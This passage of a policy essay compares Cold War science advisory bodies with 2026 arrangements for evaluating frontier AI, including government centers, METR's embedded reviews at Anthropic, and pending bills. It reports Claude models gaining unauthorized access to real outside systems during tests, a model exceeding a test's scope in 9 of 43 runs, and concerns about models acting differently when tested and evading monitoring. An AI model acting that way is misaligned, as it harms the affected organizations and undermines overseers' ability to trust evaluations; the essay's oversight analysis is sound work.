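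The halt in publication does not settle which side is right. It began before the October move, so the move did not cause it, but White House officials may already have been helping to run the center. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a test result. New publications from the center, including findings that developers dislike, would strongly support the more favorable view. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether its work is good, and other scientists cannot correct its mistakes.

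### Scientists who use public evidence

The National Academies are private bodies that Congress and federal agencies have long asked for advice. They usually do a study when an agency or foundation pays for one. Volunteer experts write the report, other experts review it, and the Academies publish it. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) lists two 2025 reports, one on AI and work and one on AI in biology, and a 2026 study of AI and cybersecurity.

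The cybersecurity study was a "rapid expert consultation", a format meant to be much faster than the Academies' normal reports, which often take more than a year. It mainly concluded that AI will increase the risks in the near term but can improve security in the long run with investment and coordination. The biology report similarly found that AI could strengthen defenses against disease but that misuse would require monitoring and precautions.

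These studies are public and cover two of the three subjects in PCAST's assignment. The third, control of the models, is harder to study from outside. A biologist can learn a lot about the risk of an engineered virus from published research, but whether a company would notice its own model evading instructions depends on the company's internal monitoring. The Academies would need the companies' cooperation to find out, however quickly they worked.

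Two international groups report on AI but do not recommend particular policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 governments have supported since a 2023 summit in Britain. The report summarizes research on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. The United Nations General Assembly created a separate scientific panel in 2025, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

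Both groups draw on many countries, so no single government or company chooses all the experts. This makes them a useful check on a purely American report. But American officials can easily ignore them. Neither group has direct access to the president, and the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members in February 2026.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies on a large scale for the first time. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

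OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named four organizations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test and study how models behave, and Goodfire specializes in the internal workings of neural networks. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. Such a request is weaker than a veto, but it could still matter if OpenAI is about to release the model being assessed.

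This is better access than most Cold War advisers to the public had. Bethe and Garwin, for example, could use only unclassified physics when they argued publicly against Sentinel. An evaluator at Anthropic can examine the evidence and publish a conclusion the company dislikes.

METR did so almost immediately. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

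In the same review, METR said it had seen examples that were redacted from the public version of Anthropic's report, and that these made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could learn that the examples existed and how they affected METR's view, but could not judge the examples for themselves. Even so, the public learned more about METR's views than it had learned from McNamara in 1967 about his advisers' views on Sentinel.

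Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair with respect to access, but bank examiners work for the government, have a legal right to see a bank's records, and belong to an agency that can force the bank to change its behavior. METR's staff work inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. If Anthropic stopped inviting them after a harsh report, they would lose all their access, as Oppenheimer did, but without the hearing he had. Evaluators who hope to stay therefore have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody threatens them.

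METR has traditionally relied on donations instead of fees from the companies it evaluates, which removes one source of pressure. Its dependence on developers for access matters more, however, because it can do little of its work if they don't let it examine their frontier models.

### The arrangements compared

The table lists these bodies alongside the older ones. JASON, RAND and the Pentagon's new Science, Technology and Innovation Board all advise the government in 2026, but only RAND is publicly known to have a substantial current program on frontier AI.

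| Body | Who asks and who pays | Who answers | What they can see | Where the answer goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST | The White House asks; members are volunteers | 13 members named in March 2026, mostly company leaders | Their own companies' secrets; no known access to other developers' | The president; AI risk report not yet public |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Senior officials | Secret intelligence and companies' incident reports | The president and his chief of staff |
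| CAISSI | The government; $10 million a year | Full-time government staff | Models that companies agree to share | The Commerce Department and the White House; publication has stopped |
| National Academies | Usually an agency or foundation | Volunteer experts | Mostly public evidence | The sponsor and the public |
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | Governments together | Scientists from many countries | Mostly public evidence | Governments and the public |
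| METR at Anthropic | Agreed with the company | Six METR employees | Much of what Anthropic's staff can see | The public, after narrow redactions |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | Agreed with the company | Four outside organizations | Whatever their scope covers | The public, after redactions and possible delays |
| JASON | Federal agencies | Academics who choose their successors | Classified government material | The agency that paid, which owns the report |
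| RAND | Agencies and private donors | Full-time researchers | Varies by project | The sponsor, and often the public |
| Science, Technology and Innovation Board | The Pentagon, sometimes Congress | Mainly former officials, officers and business people | Classified Pentagon material | Pentagon leaders |

No body in the table combines access to unreleased models, independence from both the companies and the White House, and a route to the president. METR comes closest to having the first two, at least at Anthropic. If its staff found something alarming there, they could publish it, but no official would be obliged to read it or reply. CAISI has some access and now a route into the White House, but its staff work for the president. PCAST has a route to him, but its members have little independence from the industry.

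Even setting aside the question of access, no independent body has a route to the president on frontier AI. PSAC had both independence and such a route at its best, under Eisenhower. The Academies and JASON have suitable people but no regular meeting with the president about AI.

Several of the existing channels for advice also pass through the same officials. Kratsios co-chairs PCAST and helps oversee CAISSI. Michael helps lead the task force and receives the Pentagon board's reports first. If Trump hears the same conclusion from two of these bodies, he may think they reached it independently when one official has influenced both.

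Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, has proposed a partial remedy in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expects Clayton to let the six companies that signed the accord form an organization to set their own safety standards, much as American brokerage firms do. Nguyen doubts that anyone would trust the companies to define safety by themselves, so he would have a national laboratory or a federally funded research center, such as Sandia National Laboratories, help decide what they should measure. He would also let public interest groups take objections to a government overseer.

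Such a laboratory could supply staff who know how to test dangerous technology and keep secrets, and who don't work for an AI company. But Sandia depends on the government for nearly all its money, and under Nguyen's plan its experts would advise the companies' organization and the task force. They would still have no independent way to tell the president that the task force was mistaken.

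## What carries over from weapons science to frontier AI

Vinh Nguyen's plan assumes that a laboratory built for weapons work could also help judge AI models. But frontier AI differs from bombs and missiles in who owns the secrets, how much theory is available for checking claims, how much the experts earn and how fast the technology changes. It is also easier to see part of what a rival has built in AI than in weapons. Some of these differences are smaller than they look, because Cold War advisers also dealt with private contractors, untestable software and colleagues who had something to sell.

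### Who owns the secrets

The government controlled nuclear weapons data by law, so officials could show advisers whatever they liked. A frontier model, its training records and its test logs belong to a company, so outsiders can see them only if the company agrees. The company may want to hide them from competitors as well as from foreign spies.

Missile contractors also knew things that officials did not. Convair's engineers, for example, knew how many test flights an ICBM needed before it was ready. But the government was the only customer for Convair's Atlas missile, so it could make access to the data a term of the contract. The Pentagon is one of many customers for AI models, and a developer could turn down a contract with intrusive terms. Officials have more leverage when they buy a model for secret work, and Congress could require access by law.

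A company may not know everything its own records contain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of a model's output and actions, and found three incidents. It found a fourth in August 2026 in transcripts the search had missed, which staff were assembling for METR.

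Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found no other incidents as serious. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read all 481 million. Outside reviewers would therefore have to rely on samples and AI tools, possibly the developer's own. Still, the plan to share records with METR led Anthropic to the transcripts it had missed before METR's staff had read any records.

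### Theory and testing

Physicists could reject some claims about the X-ray laser without secret data, because air absorbs X-rays. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a model will be able to do. They can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's ability to predict text, but not which dangerous skills the model will gain. To find out, they mostly train the model and then test it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

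Tests give weaker limits than physics does. If a model misbehaves at random in a share p of its tasks, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that p is below some value x, a tester needs about 3/x tests without a failure, or 3,000 for a rate of one in 1,000. The result holds only if the tests resemble the model's later work. Unlike a weapon, a model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is in a test, which Anthropic lists as another limitation.

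Weapons scientists depended on tests where theory was insufficient, as it was for the first hydrogen bomb designs. David Parnas's argument about missile defense software and Willis Ware's report on computer security are closer precedents for AI than the study of lasers. Parnas and Ware could not calculate a limit on performance, but they could explain which evidence was missing and how far to trust the system without it.

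METR's October 2026 review did the same for Anthropic's risk report. The six METR employees with staff-like access did not produce the review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

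Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that nobody had noticed. If they did, the company thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These arguments depend on one another, like the layers of a missile defense, because a model with strong hidden capabilities might pass the tests for misalignment and evade the monitoring.

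Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether the company's arguments supported its conclusion, but they could not check the company's account against its raw records. They accepted the conclusion but doubted that the methods used would reveal a higher risk. Their agreement depended mainly on the limited capabilities of the models of July 2026, so it will mean less as models improve.

METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in May about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR relied partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field since its release. Millions of users can reveal what a model can do, which was impossible with nuclear weapons, but only after the developer has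 released it.

METR's staff later got much more access, but readers could check less of their evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

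In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public learned of an important disagreement with the company but, as with many of PSAC's reports, did not have enough information to settle it.

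### What the experts have at stake

A JASON member's university salary did not depend on what a study concluded. But many of the people who know frontier models best own shares in the companies that make them. An expert with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a critical report lowered the price by 10 percent. That is 200 days' pay at the $1,000 daily rate that Parnas's panel received in 1985.

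Cold War advisers had financial interests too, such as Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge's missile contract. But an adviser's employer did not always determine the advice, as PSAC's criticism of Bell's missile defense system showed. PSAC also had professors who understood the physics as well as any contractor. Universities today cannot afford to train frontier models, so few of their researchers have comparable experience with them. A panel could exclude shareholders from membership and question them as witnesses instead, but its members would then know less about the latest methods.

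Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes unequivocally that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to withdraw from an audit. But PSAC's members were also old colleagues of the people they judged, and METR has been willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority is stronger, because a weapons laboratory could not dismiss a PSAC panel that criticized it.

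### Studies and release dates

Killian's panel on surprise attack took 22 weeks from its first meetings to its report. Missiles took years to develop, so the panel's advice was still useful when Eisenhower received it. METR published its October review about 14 weeks after the date of the models covered in Anthropic's report. It published its two November reports on the 5th, and four days later Anthropic introduced newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. A 22-week study of frontier AI could easily be out of date before it was finished.

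Some questions remain relevant from one model to the next, such as what evidence the government should require before it trusts a model with secrets. Outside scientists could set that standard over several months, and a permanent staff could apply it to each new version. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, warned that a rule requiring tests before release would be only as effective as the government's testing center. If the center cannot keep up, officials must either delay releases or approve models they have not properly examined.

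### How far behind China is

During the missile gap, analysts had to forecast Soviet missiles that nobody had seen, but anyone can download China's best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and give them the same tests as American models. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of these Chinese models was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. These estimates do not conflict, since a model can be further behind in hacking than it is overall.

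A released model shows that its developer can do at least that well, but the developer may have a better one it has not released. Suppose American companies keep their best models private for four months and Chinese companies for one. A three-month American lead in public releases would then mean a real lead of 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 months. With the delays reversed, the real lead would be zero. Satellites can photograph a data center but not the model running inside it, so they cannot settle this question the way CORONA's photographs settled the missile gap.

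In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues called the belief that the United States was far ahead "too complacent". They cited an open model from the Chinese company Tencent that beat one of Meta's open models on many tests. That was weak evidence about the best closed models, but the 2026 estimates support their warning. They wanted governments to build their own ability to detect surprises, including systems unlike anything private companies were developing.

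In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are appointed by congressional leaders, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. It also recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies.

Waiting for proof of a Chinese crash program would be dangerous if a lead of a few months could give one country lasting military superiority. In a government project, the government would also own the data, so officials could show everything to outside scientists with clearances. But the officials in charge would be judging their own product, as Vannevar Bush's staff did during the Second World War.

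The commission also offered little evidence that China had such a program. Chinese companies have built competitive models, but that does not establish what the Chinese government intends. Team B also blurred the distinction between capability and intent. Fear of a German bomb drove the original Manhattan Project, and American investigators learned late in 1944 that Germany was far from having one. Before recommending a race, the commission should have asked independent experts what China was actually building and whether a government program would be faster than the companies already competing.

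### A question for a JASON-style panel

Suppose the Pentagon asks a panel whether a particular model may run unsupervised on a classified network. The members would first have to specify the version of the model, the tools it could use and the files it could open. They would also have to define "unsupervised", which might mean that nobody approves each action in advance, even if someone reviews the logs later.

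The reasoning of Ware's task force implies that a model that writes and runs programs is more dangerous than one limited to fixed searches, even if everyone who instructs it has a clearance. The model that runs programs might exceed their instructions, or obey hostile ones that someone has hidden in a document.

| Requirement | What the panel should get | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The exact version, with its safeguards on and off | An average result for similar models could hide a flaw in this one |
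| Company records | Past incidents, an account of the training, and transcripts that the panel selects | The company may have missed something or chosen favorable examples |
| Government records | A map of the network and secret reports on likely attackers | The possible damage depends on what the model can reach |
| Tests | Thousands of realistic tasks on a copy of the network with fake secrets | Mistakes during testing should not expose real ones |
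| Time | About three months, half of it for staff to prepare the tests | Part-time members could do their share in a six-week summer session |
| Publication | A secret report for the Pentagon and Congress, and a public summary with any dissents | Readers should know which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see |

The Pentagon would pay for the study but should not be able to suppress the summary. The developer could ask the panel to remove trade secrets but not to change its conclusions. Panel members would need experience in computer security and AI testing, and none should own shares in the developer or its competitors. As the customer, the Pentagon could make the panel's access a condition of buying the model.

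If 3,000 tests produced no serious failure, the panel could be 95 percent confident that the rate was below about one in 1,000 under those conditions. Reading the records at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or 12.5 working weeks for one person. Fifteen members have 90 working weeks between them in a six-week session, so they could read them all. Checking for a rate of one in 10,000 would require 30,000 tests and 125 weeks of reading, which is more than the panel could do without AI tools.

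Even one serious failure in 1,000 tasks might be too many, because if the model performed 10,000 tasks a month, it could have ten serious failures a month. A mistaken search result would matter much less than a deleted archive or a secret file copied to the wrong network.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took actions that went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. This is not an estimate of how often it would do so on a classified network, because the testers had deliberately given it internet access and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. But a failure rate that high in any setting is a good reason to demand tests of the exact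 setup the Pentagon plans to use.

With the evidence available in late 2026, a careful panel would probably refuse general permission. It might let the model search files or draft reports on its own, but require a person's approval before it deleted anything, changed access rights or moved data to another network. The permission should lapse when the developer changes the model. Zelikow and colleagues argue that evaluators should inform the government about risks but not decide how to balance them against the benefits. The panel would therefore report the likely failure rate and the worst damage a failure could cause, and let the defense secretary decide whether the model was worth the risk.

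### The reform proposals

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes expanding the Commerce Department's small testing center into one called CAISI+. The new center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and have an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million, about 7 to 15 times the present $10 million. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff and a highly secure computing facility with no connection to outside networks. That facility might need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its models, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one.

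By law, the director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks, and could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior officials. This would give AI evaluators the route to the president that they now lack. But the memo proposes only to study whether the government needs legal power to demand access to models, so companies could still refuse to cooperate. Giving one person so much influence also carries the risk that C. P. Snow saw in Churchill's reliance on Lindemann. The memo calls for outside reviews of the center, including one by the National Academies, but these would come too late to correct a mistaken emergency warning.

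*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a release, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |
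| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act deals best with access. A company can end METR's invitation, but it could not expel a government evaluator. Evaluators would test models before the company used them internally and before release. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. Five teams as large as METR's at Anthropic would need only 30 people, though they would also need technical support.

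These evaluators would depend on the government instead of the company. The president can fire the commerce secretary, who would decide whether to block a model and might not welcome a finding that an important American product was unsafe. Congress could reduce this problem by letting evaluators publish unclassified findings and report their disagreements directly to its committees.

The bill would also take effect slowly. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Developers would probably have released several generations of models by then.

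Under the MONITOR and FRONTIER acts, much would depend on who chose and paid the verification organizations, because one that a developer could replace would have a reason to be lenient. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has moved faster than Congress by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That could bring in reviewers within weeks, but an auditor hired by the developer has the same conflict of interest.

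Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to members of Congress. Hashim (2026), who favors strong regulation, says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's experience is useful to people writing a technical law, but the company would also have to obey that law, so members of Congress need someone else to explain what the draft would do. The Office of Technology Assessment used to do that kind of work.
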